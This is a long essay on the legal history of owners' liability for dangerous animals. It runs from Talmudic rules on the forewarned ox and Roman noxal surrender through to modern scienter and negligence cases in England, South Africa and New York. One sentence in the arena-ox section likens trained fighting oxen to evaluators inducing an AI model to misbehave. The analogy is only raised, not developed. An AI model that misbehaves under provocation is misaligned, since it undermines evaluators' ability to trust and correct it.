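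The rabbis recognised patterns in time as well. An ox that gores every second ox it sees is forewarned only for alternate oxen. An ox that gores three times on hearing a ram's horn is forewarned for the sound of the horn. If an ox gores on the 15th of one month, the 16th of the next and the 17th of the one after, Maimonides does not yet accept a pattern, because the date has moved forward only twice. The ox must also gore on the 18th of the fourth month to establish the pattern.

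Sometimes the same gorings fit two patterns. Suppose an ox gores an ox on the first day, a horse on the third and a mule on the fifth, but does not gore the donkey, camel and wild donkey it meets on the days between. It may attack only oxen, horses and mules, or it may attack any animal on alternate days. Maimonides treats it as forewarned only for those three species and only on alternate days, while the Ra'avad treats it as forewarned for every species on alternate days.

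Kehillot Yaakov, a modern commentary, objects that Maimonides' answer combines two incompatible explanations. If the ox spared the donkey because it was a donkey, nothing shows that the day mattered. Abraham defends Maimonides by arguing that the evidence does not show which explanation is correct. A court should therefore treat the ox as dangerous only where both explanations predict an attack.

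The Talmud leaves some of these cases undecided. An ox might gore three oxen, then a donkey and then a camel. If the third goring is counted with the first two, the ox is forewarned only for oxen, but if it is counted with the later two, the ox is forewarned for all three species. In such cases Maimonides again has the owner pay half the damages, but lets a victim who has already seized full damages keep them.

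An ox could be forewarned for only one horn. In a chapter on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, Maimonides considers an ox forewarned for its right horn but not its left. If the owner guarded it acceptably and it still got out, he pays half damages whichever horn it used. If it were forewarned for both horns, he would pay nothing, because Maimonides follows Rabbi Yehuda's view that guarding excuses only the owner of a forewarned ox. An ox forewarned for one horn is still partly ordinary, so its owner owes the ordinary half. Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 46a* explains that an ox forewarned for both has no ordinary status left. Rabbenu Asher, a medieval authority, avoided this odd result by charging the owner half in either case.

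A court had to stone an ox after it first killed a person, so it is also hard to see how an ox could become forewarned for killing people. Greene (2023) sets out three answers from the Talmud. In the first, the ox tried to kill three people and failed each time. Rav Ashi rejected this because an intention to kill is not a killing, and proposed that the ox wounded three people who all died after the third attack. Rav Zevid proposed that the ox had killed three animals, since no court would stone it for that. His answer fits his view that a record of attacking one species normally extends to others.

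### How an ox regained ordinary status

An ox could lose its forewarned status by behaving well. Two more rabbis, Yosei and Shimon, combined the tests that Yehuda and Meir had proposed.

| Rabbi | Ox becomes forewarned | Ox becomes ordinary again |
|---|---|---|
| Yehuda | Gores on three different days | Refrains from goring for three days |
| Meir | Gores three times, even in one day | Does not gore when children handle it |
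| Yosei | Gores on three different days | Does not gore when children handle it |
| Shimon | Gores three times, even in one day | Refrains from goring for three days |

Rav Nahman reported a ruling that follows Yehuda on how an ox becomes forewarned and Meir on how it becomes ordinary again, because Yosei agrees with each of them on that point. Rava objected that one could use Shimon's agreement in the same way to reach the opposite combination. Nahman answered only that he found Yosei's reasoning sound.

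The combination makes a bad record slow to acquire and hard to clear. Yehuda's test requires the ox to see other oxen on three days and leave them alone. The children's test is stricter because it exposes the ox to people who may annoy it. Maimonides adopts the children's test but doesn't state how many times the children must play with the ox.

An ox can regain ordinary status for one kind of harm at a time, so one that stops goring but still butts is ordinary only for goring. If the ox was forewarned for Sabbaths, Maimonides requires the children to play with it on the Sabbath. Good behaviour on a weekday is no evidence that it has stopped being dangerous on the Sabbath.

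### New owners, guardians and borrowers

Maimonides rules that a forewarned ox becomes ordinary again when its owner sells it or gives it away. A change of owner does not make the ox safer, so the rule is easier to explain if forewarning depends partly on what the owner has heard, and not only on the ox's habit. But Maimonides makes no exception for a buyer who knows the ox's history. Read literally, his rule would let an owner cancel a warning by selling the ox to an informed relative.

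The early rabbis disagreed mainly about guardians. Jewish law did not hold children, deaf-mutes or people with serious mental incapacity liable for their animals. Under Mishnah 4:4, translated in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 39*, the court appointed a guardian for such an owner and gave the warning to the guardian. Rabbi Meir held that the ox became ordinary again when its owner came of age or became competent, but Rabbi Yosei held that it stayed forewarned. The Talmud explains a parallel dispute between Yosei and Sumakhos, another early rabbi, as one about whether a change of custody changes the ox's status.

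According to Maimonides, a change of custody does not end an ox's forewarned status, because the ox still belongs to the same person. It stays forewarned when a guardianship ends, and when its owner lends it or leaves it with a watchman.

The warned guardian does not own the ox, so the rabbis also had to decide who pays full damages. Rabbi Yohanan said the money comes from the orphans' property, because otherwise nobody would agree to be a guardian. Rabbi Yosei bar Hanina said the guardian pays and the orphans repay him once they grow up. Maimonides follows Yosei bar Hanina, but under the Tur, a later code, the orphans pay.

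Hadran's *Bava Kamma 40* summarises two rules about borrowed oxen that are harder to reconcile. If someone borrows a forewarned ox believing it is ordinary, he and the owner each pay half of the full damages. But if an ox becomes forewarned while on loan, it becomes ordinary again when it returns to its owner. Returning the ox therefore cancels its forewarned status, although lending it to a borrower who doesn't know of that status does not.

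*Baba Kamma 40*, in another translation, explains why the owner and borrower split the payment when the borrower knew that the ox gored but not that it was forewarned. The borrower objects that he agreed to borrow only an ordinary ox. The owner replies that the borrower would have owed half damages even for an ordinary ox. The borrower says those damages would have come out of the ox's own value. The owner answers that the borrower would have had to repay him for the ox anyway.

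### Damage that needs no warning

Forewarning applies to behaviour that is unusual for an ox. Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 14a* lists goring, pushing, biting, kicking and crouching on things to damage them. An owner needs no warning that his cow will eat vegetables or tread on pots in its path. *Damages to Property* describes animals as forewarned for eating produce, so the owner pays full damages the first time his animal eats a neighbour's crop on the neighbour's land. Yeshivat Har Etzion explains that eating and trampling are predictable and preventable because they are natural. Goring also becomes predictable once an ox has done it repeatedly.

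Maimonides also treats the wolf, lion, bear, panther and leopard as forewarned for all the damage they do, even when tame. The Restatement makes a similar distinction with the phrase "abnormal to its class".

For damage of this sort, a warning could have a different purpose. Rav Yosef, or by another account Rabba, announced a rule for goats that roamed the market and did damage while awaiting slaughter. An owner who ignored two or three warnings had to slaughter the goats at once and take his money from the butcher. The court could order this only because he meant to slaughter them anyway.

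### The arena ox

Mishnah 4:4 also exempts an ox "of the stadium" from being put to death for killing a person, because people made it gore. The rabbis read "if an ox gores" in Exodus 21:28 to mean an ox that gores of its own accord. According to Ohr Somayach's *Bava Kama 37*, Maimonides described these as oxen whose owners trained them to fight each other and set them on with a call, while Nimukei Yosef apparently had in mind bullfights held to entertain royalty.

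A killing would normally make an ox unfit for sacrifice, but the rabbis disagreed about an ox that had killed under compulsion. Rav permitted the sacrifice because of the compulsion. Shmuel did not, because the ox had still killed someone, even if it could not be held responsible.

The Mishnah rules only on whether the ox is put to death. Hadran's translation adds that the owner is exempt from liability, but the Hebrew text does not mention payment. Maimonides goes a little further and rules that oxen trained to gore each other are not forewarned for each other, so a long record of fights would not raise the owner's payment for the next one to full damages. Neither ruling settles what the owner owes if the ox kills a spectator, or whether training it to gore should count against him. A similar question arises about what the result shows when evaluators induce an AI model to misbehave.

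The Talmud discusses induced harm more directly in the case of someone who sets another person's dog on a third person. The inciter is exempt because neither he nor his property did the damage directly. The dog's owner could argue that he did nothing to the dog, but the victim could answer that the owner knew it would attack when incited and should not have kept it. Rabbi Zeira looked for an answer in the children's test, reasoning that if an ox gores children who are handling it, its owner must be liable. Abaye replied that such an ox might fail to regain ordinary status without its owner owing anything for that goring. Another attempted proof also failed. Rava added that even if the owner is liable to third parties, he owes nothing to an inciter bitten by the dog.

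## Roman noxal surrender and the master who knew

When a slave or an ox caused harm, Roman law let the owner either pay for the damage or hand the slave or animal over to the victim, an option lawyers call noxal surrender. Surrender put slaves, who were human beings the law held as property, in the power of people they had injured. A father could also surrender his sons and daughters, because Roman children stayed in their father's legal power even as adults. But a master who knew what his slave was about to do, and could have stopped it, lost the option and had to pay in full.

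### Paying or surrendering

The jurist Gaius explained noxal surrender in the *Fourth Commentary* of his *Institutes*, a second-century CE textbook for law students. When a slave or a child under paternal power stole something or did damage, the victim brought a noxal action against the master or father. A defendant who lost could either pay the damages or surrender the wrongdoer. Gaius thought it unjust for the misconduct of a slave or child to cause the master or father any loss beyond the wrongdoer's own body.

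Suppose a slave does damage of 100 and would sell for 30. The master surrenders him, and the victim receives a slave worth 30 and bears the other 70. If the slave would sell for 300, the master pays the 100 and keeps him. The master therefore loses the damages or the slave's value, whichever is less. Similarly, the owner of an ordinary ox in Jewish law never paid more than the ox was worth.

This arithmetic does not work for a son, because Roman jurists held that nobody could put a price on a free person's body. Gaius reports that jurists also disagreed about how to surrender a son. Under the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written laws (about 450 BCE), a father had to sell his son three times before losing power over him. One school also required three sales for a surrender, but Gaius's own school thought one was enough.

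By the sixth century, Romans no longer surrendered their children. In Book IV of his *Institutes*, the emperor Justinian called the practice inhumane and asked who could bear to give up a son in this way, "still more a daughter". He kept the practice for slaves, for what he considered an excellent reason. A surrendered slave who found enough money to compensate his new owner for the original wrong could ask the praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits, to free him against that owner's will.

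### Damage by animals

The Twelve Tables gave the owner of a four-footed animal the same choice. The claim was called the *actio de pauperie*, from a word for damage done by a creature that cannot commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason. Most of what we know about it comes from the Digest, Justinian's collection of excerpts from earlier jurists, translated into English in *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932).

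According to Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, the victim had a claim only if the animal had acted against its nature. His examples include a horse that habitually kicks and an ox that habitually butts. Since kicking is normal for that particular horse, "nature" must mean the nature of its kind. The Restatement's phrase "abnormal to its class" makes a similar comparison, but the Roman owner was liable even without notice. Ulpian does not withdraw the owner's right to surrender the horse because it had kicked before, so earlier kicks did not increase what a victim could recover under this action.

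An owner's or handler's carelessness came under a different law, the lex Aquilia, a third-century BCE statute on wrongful damage. If a vicious dog broke away from its handler, and someone else could have held it more firmly, Ulpian made the handler liable instead of allowing the action on animals.

Alfenus, a jurist of the first century BCE, separated the two kinds of claim in a case about an accident on the Capitoline Hill. Mules were hauling two loaded wagons uphill when the front one rolled back into the second, which crushed a slave boy. If the men steadying the front wagon had let go voluntarily, the boy's owner could sue them. If the mules had taken fright and the men had jumped clear to save themselves, he could sue the owner of the mules. If the mules had slipped and neither they nor the men could hold the load, he could not sue anyone.

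Provocation also moved liability away from the animal's owner. If a horse kicked out in pain, the person who had hurt it was liable, not its owner. If a horse kicked someone who was patting it, its owner had to pay or surrender it. When one animal provoked another into doing damage, the victim sued the owner of the animal that did the provoking. A person who provoked a dog into biting someone was liable, though the jurists disagreed about which form of action to use. The Talmud, by contrast, exempts such a person.

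Unlike the victim of a goring ox in Jewish law, a free person injured by an animal in Roman law could claim medical costs and lost earnings, but nothing for disfigurement.

The action on animals did not cover wild beasts, since ferocity is natural to them. If a bear escaped and hurt someone, its owner was not liable, because he had stopped owning it when it got away. The aediles, magistrates who supervised the streets and markets, partly filled this gap with an edict against keeping dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. If the animal injured a free person, the owner paid whatever the judge thought fair, and for other damage he paid double the loss. The edict applied whether or not anyone had warned him about the animal.

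### Liability that followed the wrongdoer

Roman jurists held that noxal liability follows the wrongdoer (*noxa caput sequitur*). Gaius explains that the victim sued whoever had the slave in his power at the time of the lawsuit, so if the master had sold the slave, the buyer was liable. If the master had freed him, the victim sued the former slave directly, and surrender was no longer possible. The same rule applied to animals, so a buyer could lose a horse because it had kicked someone before the sale. Under Maimonides' rule, by contrast, selling a forewarned ox cancels its record.

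If the slave or animal died before the trial formally began, the victim's claim against an owner who had not known of the wrong ended. If a third party killed the animal after that point, the owner could no longer surrender it, so he had to pay the damages unless he transferred his claim against the killer to the victim. In Scott's translation, the jurists valued that claim by what the option to surrender the animal was worth to the owner, not by the animal's price. Suppose the animal was worth 30 and had done damage of 100. Surrender would have cost the owner 30. Now he has lost the animal and owes 100, a total loss of 130, so the killing has left him 100 worse off.

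An owner could also lose the option of surrender by lying in court. If he denied that the animal was his and the victim proved otherwise, he owed the full amount.

### The master who knew

Under Ulpian's rule in Digest 9.4.2, a master whose slave killed with his knowledge was liable in full, as though he had done the killing himself. A master who did not know owed no more than the surrender of the slave. Ulpian repeats the point in Digest 9.2.44.1, but Scott's translation of that passage makes a master liable whenever his slave wounds or kills anyone. *The limits of culpa levissima* (Tellegen-Couperus, 2008) gives the Latin, which makes the master liable only when the slave acts "with his master's knowledge".

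A master's knowledge counted against him only if he could have prevented the act. The jurist Paul imagined a master who watches from across a river while his slave injures someone. Because the master cannot intervene, he keeps the right to surrender the slave.

This knowledge is narrower than notice of a dangerous propensity. The master had to know about the particular wrong. The passages do not impose full liability on a master who merely should have known about it, or who knew only that the slave had stolen before. A master who had heard of three earlier thefts but knew nothing of the fourth could apparently still have surrendered the slave. The owner of a forewarned ox, by contrast, owed full damages even if he was far away when it gored. The closest modern parallel is the Restatement's rule for an owner who sees a dog about to attack and does nothing.

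The master also had to own the slave when the wrong was committed. Paul considered someone who sees another man's slave commit a wrong and later buys the slave. The buyer could still surrender the slave, because he was not the master when it happened.

A master who had known remained liable even if he sold or freed the slave, or if the slave died. His liability was personal, so his heir did not inherit it. The table shows what each owner loses when a slave worth 30 does damage of 100.

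| What happened | Cost of the claim |
|---|---|
| Master did not know | 30, by surrendering the slave |
| Master did not know and sold the slave | Nothing for the seller; 30 for the buyer |
| Master did not know and the slave died before trial | Nothing |
| Master knew and could have stopped the slave | 100 |
| Master knew and the slave died before trial | 100 |

If the slave was worth more than the damage, the master's knowledge made no difference to the payment, because even an ignorant master would have paid in full to keep him. The rule mattered most to a master whose slave was worth little. Paul discussed this problem in the case of a slave with two owners, only one of whom knew of the wrong. If the victim sued the ignorant owner first, that owner could surrender the slave. Paul thought it unfair for the surrender of "a worthless slave" to free the owner who knew, so he let the victim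 sue that owner for the rest, which would be 70 in the example.

Modern scholars disagree about how widely the rule applied. Teresa Giménez-Candela argued in 1980 that only the lex Aquilia made a knowing master liable in full. For theft and other wrongs, she thought, he could still surrender the slave instead of paying, until Justinian's editors rewrote the older texts. Tellegen-Couperus replies that Ulpian and Paul both state the rule for noxal actions in general, and that no source distinguishes the kinds of knowledge on which Giménez-Candela's theory relies. D'Orazio (2025), in *Obligatio e responsabilità nelle azioni nossali*, also thinks the rule had probably become general before Justinian. Their reading is simpler because it doesn't assume that anyone altered the surviving texts.

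### Whether the slave was guilty too

The master's knowledge had not always made a difference. Celsus, a jurist of the early second century, reported that under the Twelve Tables a master could surrender a slave even for a theft the master had known about, so in the example he would have lost 30 whether or not he knew. Under the lex Aquilia, a master who knew owed the whole 100 on his own account, and Celsus thought the victim then had no noxal claim.

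Celsus explained the change by saying that the Twelve Tables required slaves to disobey an order to commit a wrong, whereas the lex Aquilia excused a slave who obeyed, because he would have been killed for refusing.

Ulpian accepted that this might excuse a slave who had acted on orders, but he asked how it could excuse one whose master had merely failed to stop him. He preferred the view of Julian, another second-century jurist, that the old noxal claim survived alongside the new one. On that view, the master's knowledge worsened his own position but did not excuse the slave.

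The disagreement mattered if the master had since sold the slave. Celsus held that the slave had done nothing wrong, so no liability followed him to the buyer. Julian and Ulpian held that the victim could sue either the old master for 100 or the buyer, who could surrender the slave. Suing the buyer was useful if the old master had no money or the victim could not prove what the master had known. Paul allowed the victim to collect only one of the two penalties.

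Alleging knowledge was also risky. A victim who sued a master for the full amount and failed to prove that the master knew could not sue again for surrender. Paul did, however, let the victim switch to that claim during the first trial.

Some scholars think Ulpian agreed with Celsus and that later editors changed the ending of the passage, but D'Orazio finds no proof of this. He takes Celsus' explanation seriously as history. Between the two statutes, Rome's conquests brought in huge numbers of slaves and owners came to treat them as tools, so it made less sense to assume that a slave could refuse an order. Even so, obedience was never a complete excuse. More than a century before Celsus, Alfenus had written that a slave who turned pirate on his master's orders could be tried for it once he was free.

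### Vengeance or limited liability

Gaius and Justinian both explained surrender as a fair limit on what a master should lose. Holmes, in *The Common Law* (1881), objected that this "puts the cart before the horse". He argued that the victim originally wanted revenge on whoever or whatever had hurt him, and sued the owner only because the owner stood in the way of that revenge. Payment came later, to buy the victim off.

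Holmes pointed out that if the law had been based on the owner's fault, the victim would have sued whoever controlled the slave or animal when it did the harm. Under Roman law, the victim instead sued the current owner, and the owner of a bear was released as soon as the bear escaped. Holmes also relied on Celsus' report that even a knowing master could once surrender his slave. If surrender began as a concession to innocent owners, it is hard to see why the oldest law extended it to guilty ones.

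According to a damaged passage in Gaius, a master could apparently free himself from liability by handing over the wrongdoer's corpse. The corpse would not compensate the victim, but it might satisfy a desire for revenge.

In *The Roman Law of Slavery*, Buckland (1908) also traced surrender to private vengeance. He thought payment began as a voluntary settlement and later became something the victim could demand. But he found no sign that the classical jurists knew this history, and their rulings did not depend on it. So Holmes may be right about how surrender began, while Gaius is a good guide to why Romans in his day kept it.

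D'Orazio suggests that the Twelve Tables required a master to surrender a guilty slave, and that any payment was a ransom. Slaves were then scarce and expensive, so a master might gladly pay to keep one. By Gaius's time the master owed money but could surrender the slave instead, which was often cheaper because slaves had lost much of their value. Daube (1939), in *Nocere and Noxa*, gives a practical reason for involving the head of the household. Slaves and children committed the same wrongs as other people but had nothing of their own to pay with.

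D'Orazio also suggests that surrender may have been meant to contain revenge rather than make it possible, by directing the victim's anger at the culprit instead of the whole clan. On this view, surrender was a limit from the start, first protecting the culprit's relatives from violence and later protecting his master from expense. He offers this as conjecture, since hardly any evidence survives from so early a period.

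Some historians have looked for traces of the clan custom in Rome's dealings with its enemies. In 320 BCE the Romans handed their defeated commanders over to the Samnites, a people of southern Italy, to escape a treaty the commanders had made. The priest's formula described the commanders as having done a *noxa*. Daube weakens this evidence by arguing that the Romans invented the ceremony for the occasion, in imitation of their own private law.

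### The deodand and the modern action

Holmes saw the same desire for revenge in the English deodand. When an animal or object caused someone's death, the Crown could claim it or its value, originally for religious purposes. He quoted a book from about 1530 on a man who kills with someone else's sword, which is forfeit although there is "no default" in its owner. As in Rome, a sale did not end the liability. If a horse struck a man and its owner sold it before the man died, the buyer lost the horse. But the deodand gave the victim's family no right to compensation, and the owner's knowledge did not affect the forfeiture. Parliament abolished it in 1846, after coroners' juries began imposing deodands on railway engines.

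The Roman action on animals still exists in South Africa, which inherited it through Dutch law. According to FAnews, a South African trade publication, the country's highest court in 1927 rejected the argument that the action should be abolished because it makes owners pay without fault. The right to surrender the animal has fallen out of use, so a liable owner now owes full compensation.

In 2017, Christiaan van Meyeren's three pit bull-type dogs attacked a passing gardener, Gerald Cloete, in a Port Elizabeth street, and Cloete lost an arm. *Cloete v Van Meyeren* (Lowe, 2018) records a claim of 2,341,000 rand. Surrendering the three dogs would have covered almost none of it, so it mattered greatly to Van Meyeren whether he could surrender them instead of paying damages.

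In *Van Meyeren v Cloete* (2020), Van Meyeren blamed a dog mauling on an intruder who, he said, had tried to break in while he was out. He asked the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa for a new defence where an outsider's negligence lets an animal loose, but the court refused and held him liable. IOL's *Court shows its bite in dog mauling case* quotes Justice Wallis's view that people should be able to "walk our streets without having to fear being attacked by dogs".

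An owner can still rely on the victim's own conduct as a defence. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *My dog’s keeper* (2020), a law firm's note on the case, explains that the victim must have been there lawfully and must not have provoked the dog or negligently contributed to the injury. Provocation is also a defence to a separate South African action for wild animals. In *Van der Westhuizen v Burger* (2017), the Supreme Court of Appeal accepted that defence and found an ostrich's owner not liable.

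Cloete also claimed in negligence, in case the Roman action failed. Earlier signs that the dogs were dangerous could have helped his negligence claim, but he did not need to prove any under the Roman action.

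## The common-law rule for animals known to be dangerous

The Roman action on animals made an owner liable even for an animal's first kick. English and American common law instead presumes that a domestic animal is harmless until its keeper has reason to think otherwise. A keeper who knows that an animal is abnormally dangerous is liable for harm resulting from that danger, however carefully they guarded the animal, and cannot hand it over instead of paying. Lawyers call this knowledge scienter, Latin for "knowingly".

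### Liability for keeping the animal

In *May v Burdett* (1846), the leading English case, a victim won a verdict against the keeper of an animal accustomed to biting people. The keeper objected that the victim had not alleged carelessness in securing it. Lord Denman rejected the objection, writing that the basis of the claim "is the keeping the animal after knowledge of its mischievous propensities". The wrong lies in continuing to keep the animal, so it makes no difference how well the keeper secured it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted Denman's passage at length in *Popplewell v. Pierce* (1852).

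Edwin Pierce, whose horse had bitten Hannah Popplewell, similarly objected that her pleading left open the possibility that her own carelessness had caused the bite. The Massachusetts court upheld the verdict against him and cited an English dog case of 1848, in which one judge remarked that the victim had "idly and superfluously" alleged a duty to take care. Denman, however, suggested a possible defence where victims had wilfully brought the injury on themselves after a warning.

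Denman's reasoning resembles Rabbi Eliezer's view that the only way to guard a forewarned ox is to slaughter it. The common law is less drastic, because it lets a dangerous dog live as long as its keeper pays for the harm it does.

Section 23 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, applies the same rule to animals with "dangerous tendencies abnormal for the animal's category". It differs from the Restatement (Second) mainly in how it treats a careless victim. Suppose an animal known to bite does $10,000 of harm to someone who ignored a warning sign, and a jury finds the victim 30 percent responsible. The owner owes $7,000 under the Third, but the full $10,000 under the Second, which does not reduce the award for the victim's carelessness.

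### Wild animals, bulls and rams

The keeper of a wild animal is liable without proof of scienter (knowledge that the animal is dangerous). In effect, the law treats the keeper as having that knowledge from the start. In *Applebee v Percy* (1874), the English judge Brett explained that this rule covers tigers and other animals that are fierce by nature. For an animal of a kind that is not usually ferocious, the victim must show that the owner had notice of earlier "symptoms of a disposition to bite mankind".

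The Restatement (Third) defines a wild animal as one that belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. According to Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of model jury instructions with commentary, strict liability also requires that the injury result from the danger typical of such an animal. Presumably, someone who trips over a sleeping bear would have to prove negligence.

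Bulls, stallions and rams are harder to classify, because they are domestic animals that everyone knows can be dangerous. Jay Rhodes, an 82-year-old farmer in Washington State, let his friend Rodney MacHugh keep sheep on his land. MacHugh bought a young ram, choosing the friendliest of three that the seller had raised by bottle, and Rhodes petted it for weeks. After MacHugh put ewes in the pasture, the ram knocked Rhodes down from behind and butted him for up to half an hour, until a neighbour distracted it. Rhodes suffered a concussion and broke five ribs, his sternum and his shoulder.

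In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), Rhodes asked the Washington Court of Appeals to make the owners of all rams strictly liable. He refused to accuse MacHugh, his friend, of negligence because he didn't think MacHugh had done anything wrong. He relied on a comment to section 23 that courts might one day impose strict liability for unusually dangerous breeds or sexes. The court declined, reasoning that farmers need virile males for breeding, that the people most exposed to rams know what they are like, and that victims can still sue a negligent owner. A ram's owner must take more precautions than a ewe's. But even where the law allows both strict liability and negligence claims, the victim bears the loss if the owner was careful and the animal had seemed gentle.

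### Proving what the owner knew

American courts differ in how much an owner must have known. Both Restatements use the phrase "reason to know". According to the definition quoted in Dog Bite Law's *Restatement of Torts*, this means the owner already has information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. "Should know" also covers what a reasonable person would have found out while carrying out a duty to others. An owner who comes home to tooth marks on the window frame and an angry note from the courier has reason to know. An owner who is out all day and never asks how the dog treats callers may not have such information, but a court could still decide that they should have asked.

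In New York, an owner can be liable if they should have known that their animal was dangerous. Illinois common law requires actual knowledge, though a court can infer it from the owner's behaviour. In a 1936 Illinois case, a woman had bought a dog to watch her property and kept it chained during the day. The court inferred that she knew it would probably bite, without requiring proof of an earlier bite. New York's highest court was more generous to the Zambitos, who had an innocent reason for regularly shutting their dog, Cecil, in the kitchen.

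New York courts do not treat the savagery of an attack as proof that the owner knew beforehand that the animal was dangerous. An owner who asks for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) must first offer evidence that they did not know. The victim must then produce enough contrary evidence to justify a trial.

Ordinary dog behaviour does not count as notice. Pospis Law's *Playful Dog Exhibited "Normal Canine Behavior", Not "Vicious Propensities"* (2013) describes a 50-pound Labrador that knocked a woman down from behind while running and playing with other dogs. A New York appeals court dismissed the woman's claim, although she was seriously hurt. As Molé explained in *Scala v Lopez*, boisterous behaviour shows awareness of a dangerous propensity only if the same behaviour caused the injury. An owner who knows that a dog knocks people over may therefore be liable when it does so again,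 but that knowledge is little evidence that the dog will bite.

### The postal carrier and the dog at the window

*Flanders v. Goodfellow* shows how a victim can prove constructive knowledge without an earlier bite. On December 8, 2018, Rebecca Flanders drove up to the Goodfellows' house to leave a package on the porch because their mailbox was missing. She heard barking and waited until she was sure the dog was indoors. The property had no warning sign, and her postal scanner showed no alert. When Stephen Goodfellow opened the door, the 70-pound dog slipped past him and lunged at her neck. It bit her shoulder and held on until Goodfellow pulled it off. The bite tore a muscle and left permanent scars.

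The Goodfellows knew the dog was hard to control. It had once dragged Michelle Goodfellow to the ground on its leash, and they had sent it to a trainer, where it scuffled with another dog. But the trainer had seen no aggression towards people, and Stephen Goodfellow said nobody had ever complained.

The strongest evidence came from the two other postal workers, who had delivered to the house over several years. One called the dog the most aggressive on his routes and said it would bite at the window, leaving saliva on the glass. The other saw it slam its face into the glass on nearly every delivery to the porch. He had not reported it because he thought he could get away quickly by the horseshoe driveway.

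The lower courts dismissed the claim because neither man could show that the Goodfellows had been home at the time. Halligan, writing for New York's highest court, thought this was a question for a jury. Both men had said that anybody in the house would have noticed the noise. If the dog behaved like this for years, a jury could infer that its owners were home for some of it, or at least doubt their claim to have seen nothing. Michelle Goodfellow had also testified that strangers did not come into the house, but did not say whether the dog was the reason. The court held only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial on whether the Goodfellows knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous.

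An owner who has seen a dog snarl and lunge at callers can be strictly liable for its first bite, so the popular phrase "one free bite" is misleading. *The Law of Bites* (1928), an article in New Zealand's *Hokitika Guardian*, traces the saying "one dog—one bite" to the idea that a victim must prove that the dog had bitten a person before. Even an earlier bite may not give notice if it was of a different kind from the later one. Where the law allows negligence claims, a careless owner can be liable for the first bite of a dog that has never shown aggression.

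### Why New York gave up relying on notice alone

New York did not clearly allow such negligence claims until *Flanders*, in its second holding, overruled *Bard v. Jahnke*. The carpenter in *Bard* had argued that breeding bulls are generally dangerous, so the farmer should have restrained this one or warned him about it. The court rejected this as an attempt to use common knowledge about bulls to prove what the farmer knew about this one. The Restatement would have allowed the argument in a negligence claim.

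*Bard* was attractive because it offered certainty. A victim who could not prove notice lost, and one judge later defended this as an "easy-to-apply bright-line rule". But the court soon began to make exceptions. In 2013 it allowed a negligence claim by a driver who had hit a cow that wandered through a neglected fence. In 2015 it refused to extend that exception to dogs. In 2020 it held that a veterinary clinic could be liable for negligence because its staff are trained to anticipate aggressive animals, although a dog's owners, who may know the dog far better, still could not be.

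*Bard* also led to results that the judges applying it disliked. In 2017 an appeals court felt bound to reject a negligence claim over a dog that had dragged a metal bicycle rack into a busy city street, where the rack struck someone. The court called the outcome "most unsatisfactory".

Any system that depends on notice alone will miss cases like the cow and the bicycle rack. A cow can cause a crash without being vicious, and a good-tempered dog can drag whatever its owner has tied it to. The owner could prevent these accidents by mending a fence or choosing a heavier post, but no record of earlier attacks would have warned of them. Negligence law covers such cases because courts applying it consider the whole situation, including the animal's temper.

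The other problem, which Halligan criticised, was that the rule rewarded owners for ignorance. Two New York lawyers, Russell and Mann (2025), make the same point in *Court Overrules Bard and Restores Negligence Liability for Domestic Animal Attacks*. Neither they nor Halligan offers evidence that New York owners learned less about their dogs than owners elsewhere. The argument about incentives is plausible, but most people who live with a dog will learn a good deal about it whatever the law is.

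### Decisions since *Flanders*

The change soon affected the case of Anthony LaRocca, who was bitten by a dog in February 2019. In *LaRocca v Lauer* (2025), the New York Appellate Division agreed that the dog's owners had no reason to know it was dangerous, so his strict-liability claim failed. Under *Bard* his case would have ended there, but the judges sent his negligence claim back to the trial court, which had dismissed it without considering whether the owners had been careless.

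In *Scala v Lopez*, by contrast, Molé dismissed both claims. The owners' nine-year-old son was walking their 70-pound dog on a leash when it dragged him towards a passer-by, Claudette Scala, and bit her calf. Scala argued that a child could not restrain such a dog, whatever its temper. Molé replied, citing older New York decisions, that even a negligence claim requires proof that the owners knew or should have known of a vicious propensity.

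This is hard to reconcile with *Flanders*. Halligan let victims prove either notice or a lack of due care, but that choice means little if both claims require notice. Under the Restatement, owners should also realise that even gentle animals can be dangerous in some circumstances. Scala might still have lost, because a jury could find it reasonable to let a boy walk a dog that had never caused trouble. But if other judges follow Molé, many bite victims will be no better off than they were under *Bard*. His view has some support outside New York in the Illinois commentary, which states that a negligence claim over a domestic animal's attack must allege that the owner knew of its vicious propensity.

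### Whether one habit gives notice of another

Because strict liability covers only the known danger, courts must decide how closely a new incident has to match the old ones. The *Hokitika Guardian* reported an English appeal about a horse standing in the street with a van. As a man crossed in front of it, the horse, though muzzled, stretched out its head and injured his face. The owner knew that it bit other horses. Lord Justice Scrutton held that this knowledge was not enough to make the owner liable for a bite to a person, and the injured man had to pay both sides' costs. Nobody had given evidence that a horse that bites other horses is likely to bite people. Rav Pappa's rule for oxen would have led to the same result.

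In *Miller v Wamp* (2025), the New York Appellate Division accepted a looser match between a dog's known propensity and the injury it caused. The owners of a rottweiler mix weighing over 100 pounds had tied it to a tree with a clothesline at a state campground. When Edward Miller walked past with two golden retrievers, the dog broke the line and attacked one of them. Miller tried to separate the animals, and the dog knocked him over and bit him. The owners knew that their dog pulled towards other dogs. They had taken it to at least two training classes to cure the habit and had fitted it with a collar designed to deter pulling. The court sent the case to trial because it was foreseeable that someone would step in and get hurt if the dog attacked another dog.

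The two decisions are compatible. Miller's injury came from the habit his opponents knew about, since the dog's interest in other dogs led to the fight in which he was hurt. The horse in the English case attacked a man when no other horse was involved. If that man had put his arm between two fighting horses, his claim would have looked more like Miller's.

*Miller* still stretches the idea of notice. The owners knew that their dog pulled towards other dogs, which many friendly dogs do, and the court allowed a jury to treat this as a warning that it might attack one. The training classes and the special collar were sensible precautions, but they strengthened the claim against the owners, unlike the precaution in the Zambitos' case.

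### The Animals Act and horses that bolt

England replaced its common-law rules on dangerous animals with the Animals Act 1971. Section 2(1) makes the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, strictly liable whether or not they knew it was dangerous. Section 2(2), quoted in the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), covers all other species. The victim must prove three things:

- (a) the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it;
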